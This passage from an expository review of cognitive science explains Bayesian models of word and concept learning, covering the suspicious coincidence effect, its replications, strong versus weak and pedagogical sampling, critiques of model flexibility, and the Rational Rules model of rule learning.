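For the third experiment, with 36 new children, the experimenter held up ten objects in turn and asked of each, "Is this a fep?" She also changed how she presented the single example. She picked it up and named it three times, so these children heard the word as often as those who saw three objects. The table shows how often adults in the first experiment and children in the third extended the word to other things. The figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, with the dog trials standing for all three. (The children actually saw terriers,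 because the dalmatians had been unusually interesting to some children in the second experiment.)

| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

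The fall from 76% to 16% is the suspicious coincidence effect in adults. The rise from 76% to 91% after three different dogs suggests that people don't simply assume a new noun names an everyday category. If they did, seeing other dogs after the first dalmatian would not have made them any surer.

The children's results are a problem for association in particular. Children extended the word to other dogs 40% of the time when one dog was named three times, but 6% of the time when three dogs were named once each, although both give the same number of pairings of word and object. They seem to have counted examples rather than namings. This makes sense if they treated the examples as draws from the category, since naming the same dog again is not a new draw.

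Children were less willing than adults to extend a word to all animals, even after seeing it applied to three different animals. Choe and Papafragou (2025) note that researchers have long observed that young children struggle with such broad words. Xu and Tenenbaum think that these words can be learned from a few examples, but that parents use them less often and the examples may come so far apart that children forget them.

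### Building the hypothesis space from similarity ratings

Xu and Tenenbaum derived their hypotheses from people's similarity ratings, whereas Tenenbaum had written the list for the number game by hand. After the word task, the adults rated the similarity of 403 pairs of objects on a scale from 1 to 9. A clustering program joined the two most similar objects, then the next most similar objects or groups, and so on until everything was in a single tree. Each group in the tree is a candidate meaning. There are groups for dalmatians, dogs, mammals, animals and construction vehicles, and one that contains the trucks and a yellow school bus.

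The height of a group in the tree is the average dissimilarity of its members, on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum use height as the stand-in for size, so the size principle becomes

P(X | h) ∝ 1/(height of h + 0.05)ⁿ

for any h that contains all n examples. The 0.05 prevents division by zero at the bottom of the tree. Height measures variety rather than number. There are far more ants than dogs, but "ant" would probably count as the smaller category because ants look so alike.

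A group's prior is proportional to the length of the branch above it, which is the height of the next group up minus the group's own height. A long branch means the group's members are much more like each other than like anything outside it. The prior is proportional to 0.131 for dogs, but only 0.023 for the slightly smaller group of dogs with a lot of white in their coats. Without this difference, the size principle would lead the learner to prefer the white-coated dogs whenever the examples fitted both groups.

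A second version of the model multiplies the priors of "dog", "pepper" and "truck" by ten. This is because adults almost always label things with everyday names, so a new word is likely to be one too.

An earlier version of the tree shows how the preference and the size principle interact. Tenenbaum and Xu (2000), in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, calculated that one dalmatian favours "dalmatian" over "dog" by about 4 to 1, and that three favour it by about 65 to 1. Suppose these are the only two meanings, the branches above them are equally long, and "dog" gets the tenfold preference. After one dalmatian, "dog" is still 2.5 times as probable as "dalmatian", so the learner should accept a dog of another breed with probability 0.71. After three, "dalmatian" is 6.5 times as probable as "dog", and the probability of accepting the other dog falls to 0.13. These simplified results are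 close to the adults' 76% and 16%.

The full model's predictions correlated with the adults' average choices at 0.89 without the preference for everyday categories and 0.99 with it. For the children in the third experiment, the correlations were 0.91 without the preference and 0.89 with it, so it didn't help. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people may acquire the preference as they learn how others use words. As in the number game, the model's predictions narrowed after several examples only when it included the size principle. Without hypothesis averaging, its predictions were the same for one dalmatian as for three different dogs.

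The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only 12 averages and Xu and Tenenbaum chose the factor of ten to fit them. The similarity ratings also came from the same people after the word task, and they were told to focus on whatever had mattered in their earlier choices. The tree may partly reflect the judgments it is supposed to predict. The contrast between one example and three is visible in the raw percentages, so it doesn't depend on the correlation or the tree.

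The same reasoning may apply to categories that overlap without one containing the other. In a study by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell, which Xu and Tenenbaum discuss, people who saw an irregular lump of unfamiliar material preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several lumps with the same odd shape, they preferred "a blicket", as if it named a kind of object. Xu and Tenenbaum argue that this is because people distinguish more shapes than materials, so several random pieces of a material would be unlikely to have the same shape by coincidence.

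### Showing the pictures one after another

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, offered an explanation based on memory and comparison. When three green peppers lie side by side, people can notice small shared details, such as a dark patch near the stem, and reject peppers without it. When the peppers appear one after another, people may remember only a general impression and accept a wider range. In daily life, examples of a word seldom appear side by side.

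The researchers tested this idea on 58 adults in three experiments. When the pictures appeared together, people extended the word to other members of the everyday category 48% of the time after one example and 11% after three similar ones, much as Xu and Tenenbaum had found. When the three pictures appeared in turn for a second each, the effect reversed, and people extended the word 31% of the time after one example and 53% after three. With six pictures shown in turn, the figures were 40% and 52%, not a significant difference.

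The Bayesian model can't produce a reversal, because extra dalmatians always favour the narrower meaning under strong sampling and make no difference under weak sampling. Six dalmatians should also have narrowed people's guesses more than three.

But the experiments also differed in the order of the trials. When the pictures appeared in turn, the trials with several similar examples always came before those with one. Spencer and colleagues checked the effect of this order in two extra experiments, in which the pictures appeared together. The gap between one example and three was only 8 and 4 percentage points in these experiments, compared with 38 in the original one. This suggests that the order did matter, although Spencer and colleagues concluded that it didn't.

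### Twelve experiments on the order of trials

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, tested which detail was responsible. They ran 12 online experiments, ten of them preregistered, with 50 adults in each. The experiments varied whether the pictures appeared together or one after another, whether the single example or the three similar examples came first, whether both trials used the same word, and how the trials were grouped.

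The next table gives the range of effects they found, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Positive values mean people extended the word less widely after three similar examples than after one. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

| Presentation | Single example first | Three examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
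| Pictures in turn | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

When the single example came first, the effect was large in all six experiments, whether the pictures appeared together or in turn. It was smaller than the 2.0 that Lewis and Frank calculated for Xu and Tenenbaum's adults, but first estimates of an effect are often too large. When the three examples came first, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. In a combined analysis that included the earlier studies, order made a difference of 1.44 and timing had no reliable effect on average.

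Lewis and Frank explain this by proposing that people don't treat the trials as separate. Someone who has just seen three dalmatians counts the single dalmatian in the next trial as a fourth, which gives them even more reason to think the word means "dalmatian". This is a plausible use of the size principle, although Xu and Tenenbaum did not predict it. However, people behaved the same way when the later trial used a different word, which should have suggested a different category. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the reversal when the pictures appeared one at a time. Lewis and Frank speculate that people found these sequences harder to take in and defaulted to "dog".

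If people link the trials, the usual order could also exaggerate the effect, because someone who sees one dalmatian and later sees three may take the change as a hint. The experiments with children avoid this problem because each child saw only one example per word or only three, and the gap was still large (40% versus 6%). So the effect looks dependable when people see the examples within a few seconds and have not just seen others like them. The evidence comes mostly from dogs, peppers and trucks, though Xu and Tenenbaum also mention consistent results with invented objects.

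### Can comparison explain it as well?

In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues turned the comparison account into a simulation of neural activity. Each picture produces a peak of activity on a scale that places similar objects near each other. The peaks inhibit the activity around them and become narrower when pictures appear together, but spread out when pictures appear one at a time. The simulation extends the word to a new picture if that picture triggers a peak of its own.

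This model fitted the data from Spencer and colleagues better than the Bayesian one. Its typical error across the first two experiments was 17 percentage points, versus 21 for the Bayesian model. Without further adjustment, its typical error in the experiment with six pictures was 14 points, versus 21 again for the Bayesian model. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, the Bayesian model did worse in that experiment than predicting 50% for every picture.

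However, Jenkins and colleagues adjusted 19 parameters by hand, while the Bayesian model had two. A bigger problem is that they used only Spencer's experiments, where the timing and the order of trials changed together, and did not cite Lewis and Frank. If the effect depends on comparing pictures side by side, showing them in turn should remove it whichever trials come first. Lewis and Frank showed pictures in turn in three experiments, with 50 people in each, and found the effect at full strength. Comparison may well contribute to the reversal, but it doesn't explain the main effect as well as the Bayesian account. Spencer and colleagues also acknowledge that comparison does not straightforwardly explain why it matters who picked the examples.

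Some results are hard for either side to explain. *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious*, a 2011 conference paper, describes a replication in which children who knew more about the categories showed a weaker effect. Adults prefer everyday categories too and show a large effect, so a stronger preference for those categories does not easily explain the children's results. In a second experiment, stressing the new words repeatedly made the effect disappear in all the children.

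### When the examples are further apart

In Lewis and Frank's experiments, the pictures shown one at a time all appeared within six seconds, but a child may go days between seeing one dalmatian and the next. Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell (2017), in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, came closer to the child's situation by having adults learn words across separate scenes. They found little sign of the effect after three dalmatians, and the adults still tended to choose "dog" after five.

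*Spotting Dalmatians* reports similar results for 32 children. Even when a word had referred only to dalmatians, the children strongly preferred to interpret it as "dog", unless they were also learning contrasting words at the same narrow level. To explain this, the paper proposes that learners carry a meaning from one scene to the next, rather than the set of examples.

That alone would stop the size principle from working. A Bayesian learner must remember how probable each meaning has become, though not each dalmatian. In the simplified calculation above, one dalmatian leaves "dog" ahead by 2.5 to 1. A learner who remembers only the winning guess and starts afresh each time will therefore choose "dog" after every dalmatian, and the evidence from seeing only dalmatians will never accumulate.

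A direct hint can partly replace additional examples. In a second experiment in *Spotting Dalmatians*, some of the 20 children reached the narrow meaning when they heard "It's a kind of dog." Xu and Tenenbaum's model can use such a hint by giving zero likelihood to any meaning that extends beyond dogs. If the learner also assumes that no two words mean exactly the same thing, that rules out "dog" itself, and a single dalmatian can be enough to learn the narrow meaning.

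## Whether it matters who chose the examples

In the dalmatian experiments, someone who knew the word picked the examples, so people had good reason to assume strong sampling. Several other experiments have kept the examples the same and changed only their source, to test whether people generalize differently when they have less reason to assume strong sampling.

### A teacher's examples and a learner's own

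In a second 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum ran one such test with 14 adults and 24 children. In one condition, a teacher who knew the new word picked out three objects of the same narrow kind. In the other, the teacher picked only the first object, and the learner picked two more and found out whether the word applied to them. Both groups ended up with three labelled examples of the same kind.

Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the study with objects that make the prediction easy to calculate. Fifteen objects had the same shape and were divided into three groups of five by colour and pattern. Suppose the word names either all 15 objects or only one group of five. A teacher who draws three different examples of the word at random picks a particular set from that group with probability 1/10 if the word names five objects, and 1/455 if it names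 15. Three examples from the teacher therefore favour the narrow meaning by 45.5 to 1. If the learner picks the second and third objects, the narrow meaning is favoured by just 3 to 1, because only the first object is drawn from the concept and the other two would get a "yes" under either meaning.

Xu and Tenenbaum found, as predicted, that adults and children extended the word less widely when the teacher had picked all three examples. The estimated effects were large (Cohen's d was 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children) but very uncertain because so few people took part. The 95% interval for adults ran from 0.01 to 2.97.

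Lewis and Frank ran five replications, four online and one in person. In the first, with 195 people after exclusions, the effect was only 0.17 and could easily have been zero. The teacher in that version was a line of text on a screen, so they added a picture of one in the next. Across all five experiments, people responded to who had picked the examples, but much less strongly than in the original study.

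Learners who pick their own examples don't always pick the ones the experimenter needs, so Lewis and Frank had to exclude 21 people from their first experiment. Those who remained had chosen two more objects just like the first, perhaps because they already suspected a narrow meaning. If so, the two groups would look more alike than they should.

### Infants and squeaking balls

In 2010, Hyowon Gweon, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz looked for a similar sensitivity in 15-month-old infants. Davis and Marcus (2014) describe the experiment in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*. Each infant saw a box of blue and yellow balls, which was three quarters blue for some infants and three quarters yellow for others. The experimenter took out three blue balls one at a time and squeezed each to make it squeak, then handed the infant a yellow ball that made no sound. An infant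 who expects yellow balls to squeak should try squeezing it.

Suppose that either all the balls squeak or only the blue ones do, and that the experimenter picks from the balls that squeak. Drawing three blue balls then favours "only blue" by (4/3)³, or about 2.4 to 1, if three-quarters of the balls in the box are blue, and by 4³, or 64 to 1, if only a quarter are. But if the experimenter takes balls from the box at random and then tests whether they squeak, three squeaking blue balls are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the infant learns nothing about whether yellow balls squeak.

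The infants squeezed the yellow ball less when the box was mostly yellow, as expected if they assume strong sampling. When the researchers added cues that the draws were random or deliberate, the infants' behaviour changed in the direction the model predicts. But the calculation depends on which hypotheses an infant considers, a question Davis and Marcus take up in their note.

### Sentences that never come up

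A phrase that never comes up, such as "than she's", counts as evidence against a broad rule only under strong sampling. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, tested this with adults learning an invented language.

In the first experiment, 22 people learned four verbs from 96 three-word sentences. The language had three possible word orders, one of which was always wrong. One verb was correct in both of the other orders, and two were correct in only one of them. The fourth verb, the critical one, appeared 18 times in one order and never in the other, so people could not be certain from the sentences whether the missing order was allowed.

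Everyone saw the same sentences and learned which were grammatical. One group heard the correct sentences from an adult who always spoke properly and the incorrect ones from a child who never did. The other group took a quiz, guessing whether each sentence was grammatical and then receiving the answer. An adult speaker who could use the verb in the missing order would probably have done so within 18 sentences, but a quiz might not have included it.

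Most people who had heard the speakers rejected the missing order, while most of those who had taken the quiz accepted it. Hsu and Griffiths found the same difference when they tested 50 people on a language with more flexible verbs, and again when they tested 80 people on a rule about contractions.

The quiz group had noticed that the order was missing. When they wrote their own sentences in the first experiment, they put the critical verb in that order only 20% of the time. They seem to have learned how often each order occurred without taking a low frequency to mean that an order was wrong.

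Hearing the speakers may also have made people stricter in general. In the first experiment, the speaker group accepted the fully flexible verb only about 70% of the time, although they had heard it in both orders, while the quiz group always accepted it. The speaker group was also stricter overall in the experiment on contractions, but there the two groups did not differ significantly on the fully flexible form. They still disagreed about the missing form, so general strictness can't be the whole explanation. The speaker group had also heard incorrect sentences, which a strong-sampling learner doesn't need. When Hsu and Griffiths removed these sentences in a control experiment, the groups differed in the same direction, but the difference was only marginally significant.

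### Similar and varied evidence

People are usually more willing to believe that all mammals have some property if they hear that lions and cows have it than if they hear that lions and tigers do. Psychologists call this the diversity effect. An older explanation is that lions and cows together resemble more kinds of mammal. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) argue that the effect also depends on how people think the animals were chosen.

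In one example, a learner hears that dogs and wolves produce a substance called leptine. There are about 36 species of canine and 5,000 of mammal. When somebody picks two animals at random from a list of leptine producers, dogs and wolves are nearly 20,000 times more likely to be chosen if only canines produce leptine than if all mammals do. When somebody picks two animals at random and then tests them for leptine, a positive result for dogs and wolves doesn't favour either hypothesis. With dogs and koalas, how the animals were chosen hardly matters, because no category narrower than mammals includes both. The diversity effect should therefore shrink when people think the animals were picked without regard to leptine, mainly because people become more willing to generalize from similar animals.

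Hayes and colleagues tested this with 184 people, who rated arguments on a scale from 1 to 7. One argument concluded that all mammals have a property because rabbits, raccoons and squirrels have it, and another drew the same conclusion from dogs, rats and whales. Half the participants read that somebody had deliberately chosen the animals to show the variety of living things with the property. The other half read that a student had picked them by opening a book at random pages. Extra arguments supported each story, and those in the random condition included odd mixtures such as chickens, condors and coconuts.

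Varied animals got higher ratings than similar ones overall (5.08 against 4.48), and the random condition got higher ratings than the deliberate one (5.23 against 4.33). As predicted, the diversity effect was smaller in the random condition, but it did not disappear. The data were 36 times as probable if the size of the effect depended on the story as if it did not. About 30% of people in the deliberate condition showed little or no diversity effect.

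The instructions in the deliberate condition implied more than strong sampling, though. If someone who wants to show variety lists only rabbits, raccoons and squirrels, that strongly suggests the property doesn't extend much further. Strong sampling, a random draw from the animals with the property, would give weaker evidence of this. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often confuse strong sampling with helpful selection, but argue that the distinction isn't crucial for this effect.

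Extra evidence can even make people less willing to generalize. Hayes and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who heard that grizzly bears had a property became less confident that all mammals had it after learning that black bears had it too. Ransom, Perfors and Navarro reversed this effect by encouraging people to assume weak sampling. But in *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, Bosch found that a more varied set of contrasting items made people generalize less whether the experiment suggested strong or weak sampling.

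### Mixtures of strong and weak sampling

Real examples often lie somewhere between the two assumptions. Navarro and colleagues imagine somebody learning how strong beer is. The first two beers are Victoria Bitter, at 4.6% alcohol, and the next two are other Australian beers at 4.6% and 4.5%. If these were four random draws from all the world's beers, they would be good evidence that beer is always between 4% and 5%. But the second Victoria Bitter adds nothing to the first, and bars that serve one of these brands often serve the others, so a Belgian beer at 8.5% shouldn't astonish the drinker.

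Navarro and colleagues model this with a number θ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given example is a genuine draw from the concept. Otherwise the example could have been any of the N items in the domain, and it carries no information about the concept's size. The likelihood of one example under a rule h that includes it is

θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/N

Suppose the examples are four multiples of ten, N is 100, and the candidate rules are "multiples of ten", with 10 members, and "even numbers", with 50. At θ = 0.5, each example has a likelihood of 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055 under the first rule and 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 under the second. The likelihood ratio is about 3.7 for each example and about 181 for all four together.

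| θ | Advantage of "multiples of ten" per example | After four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong sampling) | 5 | 625 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 181 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 9 to 1 |
| 0 (weak sampling) | 1 | 1 to 1 |

A learner with θ = 0.1 needs 12 examples to become as confident as a strong-sampling learner is after four. Learners with any θ above zero eventually reach the same rule, which is reassuring for theories of how children learn language over many years. But θ matters a lot when a learner has only a few examples.

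To estimate θ, Navarro and colleagues asked 22 students about the temperatures at which a bacterium survives, the soil acidity that gives a flower its colour, and the hours when a bandicoot looks for food. The students saw a few positive examples, rated 24 other values, and gave new ratings after seeing more examples. The repeated ratings were needed because a learner who expects a narrow range and one who assumes strong sampling can give the same answers to a single set of examples. Only the strong-sampling learner narrows the range further when new examples fall within the range of the old ones.

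People narrowed their guesses only slightly. Where the outermost example on one side stayed the same, their ratings beyond it fell by 2.3 percentage points on average. The best-fitting value of θ was often close to zero for the bacterium and the soil, and usually higher for the bandicoot. Within the bacterium task, one person's answers fitted θ = 0.02 and another's fitted 0.47. Their ratings were similar after three examples but moved apart as more arrived. In the bandicoot task, some people's answers fitted θ = 1.

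In the second experiment, 20 new people read a changed story. Some read that a local guide had given them tasty fruit, and others that they had gathered it themselves more or less at random. This made no difference to θ, which the theory doesn't easily explain. Navarro and colleagues suggested that the story's hint about how the fruit was chosen was too subtle.

Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013), in *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories*, tested that suggestion with a more explicit story. They told some of the 318 participants that scientists had selected temperatures at which a bacterium was alive, and told others that an automated process had tested various temperatures. This time, people who read about the scientists generalized less widely, and their answers fitted higher values of θ. Adding a few examples still didn't reliably narrow people's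 guesses about a single kind of bacterium, even in the scientist condition, but adding examples did narrow them in a follow-up that used many more.

### Teachers who choose for effect

A good teacher doesn't pick examples at random from the concept. Someone explaining "mammal" might choose a bat and a whale, because three dogs would leave the learner thinking of dogs. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths gave a mathematical account of such pedagogical sampling in 2014. The teacher chooses examples by their effect on the learner, and the learner allows for this when interpreting them. For a hypothesis h and examples d, with ∝ meaning "proportional to":

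P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. The teacher's and learner's equations depend on each other, so a modeller starts with a teacher who samples at random and works out what the learner would conclude. The modeller then recalculates the teacher's choices based on those conclusions, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

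Suppose the friend with the six-sided or ten-sided die looks at the die and chooses one face to report. If the friend chose at random, a learner who heard 3 would give the six-sided die a probability of 0.63. But a helpful friend with the ten-sided die will prefer numbers above six, because they rule out the six-sided die. With α = 1, this friend picks such a number 64% of the time instead of 40%. A learner who expects this and hears 3 gives the six-sided die a probability of 0.74, because a friend with the other die would probably have said something else. After further rounds of this reasoning, the friend picks a number above six 80% of the time, and the learner's probability settles at 0.83. With α = 2, it settles at 1.

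Pedagogical sampling therefore lets people communicate more with each example, but wrongly assuming it can mislead the learner. If the friend was just rolling the ten-sided die, a low number would come up 60% of the time and push the learner towards the wrong answer. A robot runs the same risk if it wrongly assumes its user is teaching it.

Children can also miss something true by trusting a teacher. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) studied how preschool children explored a toy with several functions. When a knowledgeable adult demonstrated one function, the children discovered fewer of the others than when the same function seemed to be triggered by accident. It was reasonable to infer that the toy did nothing else, because a teacher who knew of other functions would normally have shown them.

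Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied both teachers and learners in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. Their 151 teachers had to convey three short patterns of orange and green beads by making a single ten-bead necklace that contained all three. There are 220 possible sets of three patterns, and every necklace fits several of them. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three patterns, but the first also fits 13 wrong sets and the second fits 46, so a helpful teacher should prefer the first.

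The pedagogical model predicted teachers' choices better than a model that picks any valid necklace at random. It also explained why people made simple necklaces, since these can usually be misread in fewer ways. A model that favored simplicity for its own sake did worse. But people's necklaces were even simpler than the pedagogical model predicted, and people often made necklaces that showed the patterns one after another from left to right. Adding a preference for this order improved the fit.

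Ham and colleagues then showed necklaces to 295 learners without telling them who or what had made them. Learners identified more patterns from the pedagogical model's necklaces than from random ones, and the most from those made by people. But when learners made new necklaces, the pedagogical model's examples helped no more than random ones. On average, learners identified only about one pattern in three. An ideal learner who assumed the examples were random would have done only slightly better, so a single necklace contains little information.

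### Choosing the assumptions after seeing the data

A modeller who can choose between strong, weak, mixed and pedagogical sampling after seeing people's answers can fit a wide range of results. Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2011 that Bayes' rule itself explains little, because a model's predictions depend mostly on its hypotheses and priors, which researchers often chose without measuring people's environments or studying how their minds work. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis went further in 2012, arguing that researchers could adjust priors and likelihoods until a model fitted almost anything, and seldom compared their models with non-Bayesian ones. In 2013, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis complained that researchers reported the tasks on which their models did well and changed their assumptions from one task to the next, including the response rule that turns a learner's posterior into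 an answer.

For example, suppose a person who has seen four multiples of ten favours "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by only 9 to 1, instead of 625 to 1. A modeller could get 9 to 1 by setting θ to 0.1, by keeping θ at 1 and giving "even numbers" a prior 70 times higher, or by keeping θ at 1 and adding a response rule that raises the odds to the power 0.34.

More examples can distinguish some of these explanations. After four more multiples of ten, the adjusted prior predicts odds of about 5,600 to 1, while θ = 0.1 predicts only 79 to 1. But the response rule also predicts 79 to 1, and for these two candidate rules it matches θ = 0.1 after any number of examples. To distinguish the response rule from θ = 0.1, the modeller would need to test candidate rules of other sizes.

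Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012 that the Bayesian approach is a framework, much like neural networks, and that experiments test particular models within it. On this view, finding out which prior fits people's behaviour is a way to learn what they assume, and doesn't imply that they reason perfectly. Goodman and colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis in 2015 that there were independent reasons for the modelling choices the critics had called arbitrary, and that the main predictions still held after reasonable changes to those choices.

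The point about frameworks is fair, but it means that each model needs its own evidence. The best protection is an experiment that sets the sampling assumption through what participants see or read. Xu and Tenenbaum's comparison of teachers and learners does this, as do the experiments by Hsu and Griffiths and by Hayes and colleagues. Random assignment should give both groups similar priors and response habits, so a modeller can't explain the difference by adjusting those for one group. Lewis and Frank's fifth experiment is the safest because it was a large, preregistered repeat of their fourth.

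The objection applies to these studies, except to the direction of the effect. Hayes and colleagues derived the expected pattern from a simulation, but they used the same ratings they wanted to explain to estimate how varied each set of animals seemed to people. The close match between their curves and the data is therefore weak evidence.

Gweon and colleagues' comparison of the two boxes is more open to criticism, because they inferred from the infants' behaviour that strong sampling was the default. The conditions with explicit cues are a better test. Ham and colleagues preregistered both experiments, but they added the left-to-right preference to explain a mismatch in the teachers' necklaces, so that preference still needs to be tested on new necklaces.

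The objection applies fully to Navarro and colleagues' values of θ, because they estimated those values from the same answers that the values describe. They also used a cover story to test a prediction made in advance, and the prediction failed. Saying afterwards that the story was too subtle is the kind of explanation that critics worry about, but Vong and colleagues used it to make a new prediction, which succeeded. But neither group predicted any individual's θ before seeing that person's answers.

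## Rules built from "and", "or" and "not"

The models of the number game and of word learning both used finite lists of hypotheses, and a learner can never arrive at a rule missing from its list. Another approach gives the learner a few basic features, such as "red" and "circle", and a grammar for combining them with "and", "or" and "not". The grammar can produce an unlimited number of rules and gives each one a prior, which is generally higher for shorter rules. Psychologists already had evidence that people find shorter rules easier to learn.

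### Six ways to divide eight objects

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories of objects with three features, each of which has two values. An object might be red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large, which makes eight possible objects. There are 70 ways to put four of them in a category and leave four out. These fall into six types if we ignore which feature or value is used where.

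The table gives an example of each type. The third column shows the number of features in the shortest rule that uses "or" to join groups of features linked by "and". The fourth shows how many of the eight objects the best single-feature rule classifies correctly.

| Type | Members of the category | Features in shortest rule | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red things | 1 | 8 of 8 |
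| II | Red circles and blue squares | 4 | 4 of 8 |
| III | Small red things and large circles | 4 | 6 of 8 |
| IV | Things with at least two of: red, circle, small | 6 | 6 of 8 |
| V | Red things, but with the large blue square in place of the large red one | 7 | 6 of 8 |
| VI | Small red circle, large red square, large blue circle, small blue square | 12 | 4 of 8 |

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) gives the usual order of difficulty. People make the fewest errors on Type I, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and the most on Type VI. Type II's place in this order is less certain than that of Types I and VI. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) describes Type II as about as hard as Types III to V.

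In 2000 Jacob Feldman found that the length of the shortest formula predicted difficulty well across a wide variety of such categories. Length explains why Type I is easy and Type VI is hard. It doesn't explain why Types II and III differ in difficulty, since both need four features in the table's format. Nor does it explain why people find short formulas easier.

### How a grammar produces a prior

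Suppose a grammar builds each rule at random. The rule is a single feature with probability 1/2, "A and B" with probability 1/4, or "A or B" with probability 1/4. A and B are rules built the same way, so a rule can be any length. The features are red, blue, circle and square, all equally likely. Every object is either red or blue, so "not red" means "blue" and the grammar doesn't need "not".

Generating the rule "red" means choosing a single feature and then choosing red, so its prior is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Generating "red and circle" means choosing "and" and then building each half, so its prior is 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/256, which is 32 times lower. Each further feature divides the prior by 32 again. The modeller doesn't have to add a penalty for length, because a longer rule needs more choices and each choice multiplies the prior by a number below one.

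A learner with this prior needs evidence to accept a longer rule. Suppose each object that a rule misclassifies multiplies the rule's likelihood by e⁻², or about 0.14. The learner sees several red circles labelled "yes" and one red square labelled "no". "Red" misclassifies the square, which divides its likelihood by 7.4, but the prior favours it by a factor of 32, so it is still 4.3 times as probable as "red and circle". The learner treats the square as an exception. After a second red square labelled "no", the likelihood of "red" has been divided by e⁴, or about 55, and "red and circle" is 1.7 times as probable as "red".

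The experimenter chooses the objects whether or not they belong to the category, which is weak sampling, so the size principle does not apply here. The likelihood depends only on how well a rule predicts the labels "yes" and "no", and the "no" examples count against a rule that is too broad.

If the learner saw only red circles labelled "yes", it would keep preferring "red" to "red and circle" by 32 to 1, however many it saw. Under strong sampling, with the four combinations of colour and shape equally common, each red circle would double the odds in favour of "red and circle". The two rules would be equally probable after five examples, and "red and circle" would be more probable from the sixth.

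### Rational Rules

Goodman and colleagues built a model of this kind called Rational Rules. Each of its rules is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of features joined by "and". Each object that a rule misclassifies multiplies the rule's likelihood by e⁻ᵇ, where a larger b makes the learner less willing to accept exceptions.

The model averages over all possible probabilities for the grammar's choices, treating each set of probabilities as equally likely beforehand. As a result, a rule that mentions one feature twice gets a higher prior than a similar rule that mentions two different features. This gives Type II, which uses two features, a small advantage over Type III, which uses three. With b set to 3, the model's error rates for the six types were 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, which matches the order of difficulty for people.

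Goodman and colleagues also applied the model to a much-studied task from 1978, in which people learn to sort nine objects with four two-valued features into categories A and B. The two best single-feature rules each classify seven of the nine objects correctly. A rule that uses all four features gets all nine right, but its prior is tens of thousands of times lower. When b is 1, single-feature rules have the highest posteriors. When b is 6, the four-feature rule has the highest posterior, at 0.059, compared with 0.027 for each of the two best single-feature rules.

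Showing the learner the same set of objects N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N, so the model moves from simple, approximate rules to longer, exact ones as training goes on. People did the same in another task that Goodman and colleagues modelled. They first relied on two features that were each useful but imperfect, and later on a more complicated but always accurate relation between two other features.

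When b is 1, the model makes the odd prediction that Type II becomes harder than Types III, IV and V, presumably because a learner who tolerates many exceptions relies on single features, which are no better than guessing for Type II. People show this order when the features are hard to perceive separately, and so do rhesus monkeys. Goodman and colleagues leave open whether the match is a coincidence.

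Rules had become unpopular in psychology partly because people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, which a strict definition doesn't seem to allow. In the nine-object task, for instance, people put the prototype of category A, an object that resembled most members of A, in that category 82% of the time, although they had never seen it in training. Rational Rules predicts this without storing a prototype. The most probable rules disagree about many objects but all put this one in A, so hypothesis averaging gives it a high probability of being in A.

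The model explained 98% of the variation in people's average answers on this task. Two older models did about as well (98% and 96%), but they had at least four adjustable parameters, while Rational Rules had only one, b. The averages can't show whether each person weighs many rules or holds just one. Goodman and colleagues prefer the explanation that each person ends up with one or a few rules drawn at random from the posterior. To test it, they looked at each person's whole pattern of answers to seven new objects. With one rule per person and a little random error, the model explained 85% of the variation in how common the patterns were. Predicting each answer separately from the group averages explained 24%.

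In those tasks, people had seen at least half of the possible objects during training. Goodman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with far fewer examples. They showed 47 students drawings of "amoebas" with seven two-valued features, giving 128 possible amoebas. For each species, students saw three to six members and two non-members for up to 30 seconds, then classified all 128. With no parameters fitted, the model predicted the answers better than chance in 85% of the 140 runs.

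Most students seem to have used rules with only one or two features, and not always the rules that best fitted the examples. One student's answers agreed 97% of the time with a single-feature rule that misclassified one of the five training examples, although another single-feature rule fitted all five. The examples were random, so there was no intended rule to find, but if a teacher had meant the better rule, this student would have missed it.

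### Testing candidate mental languages

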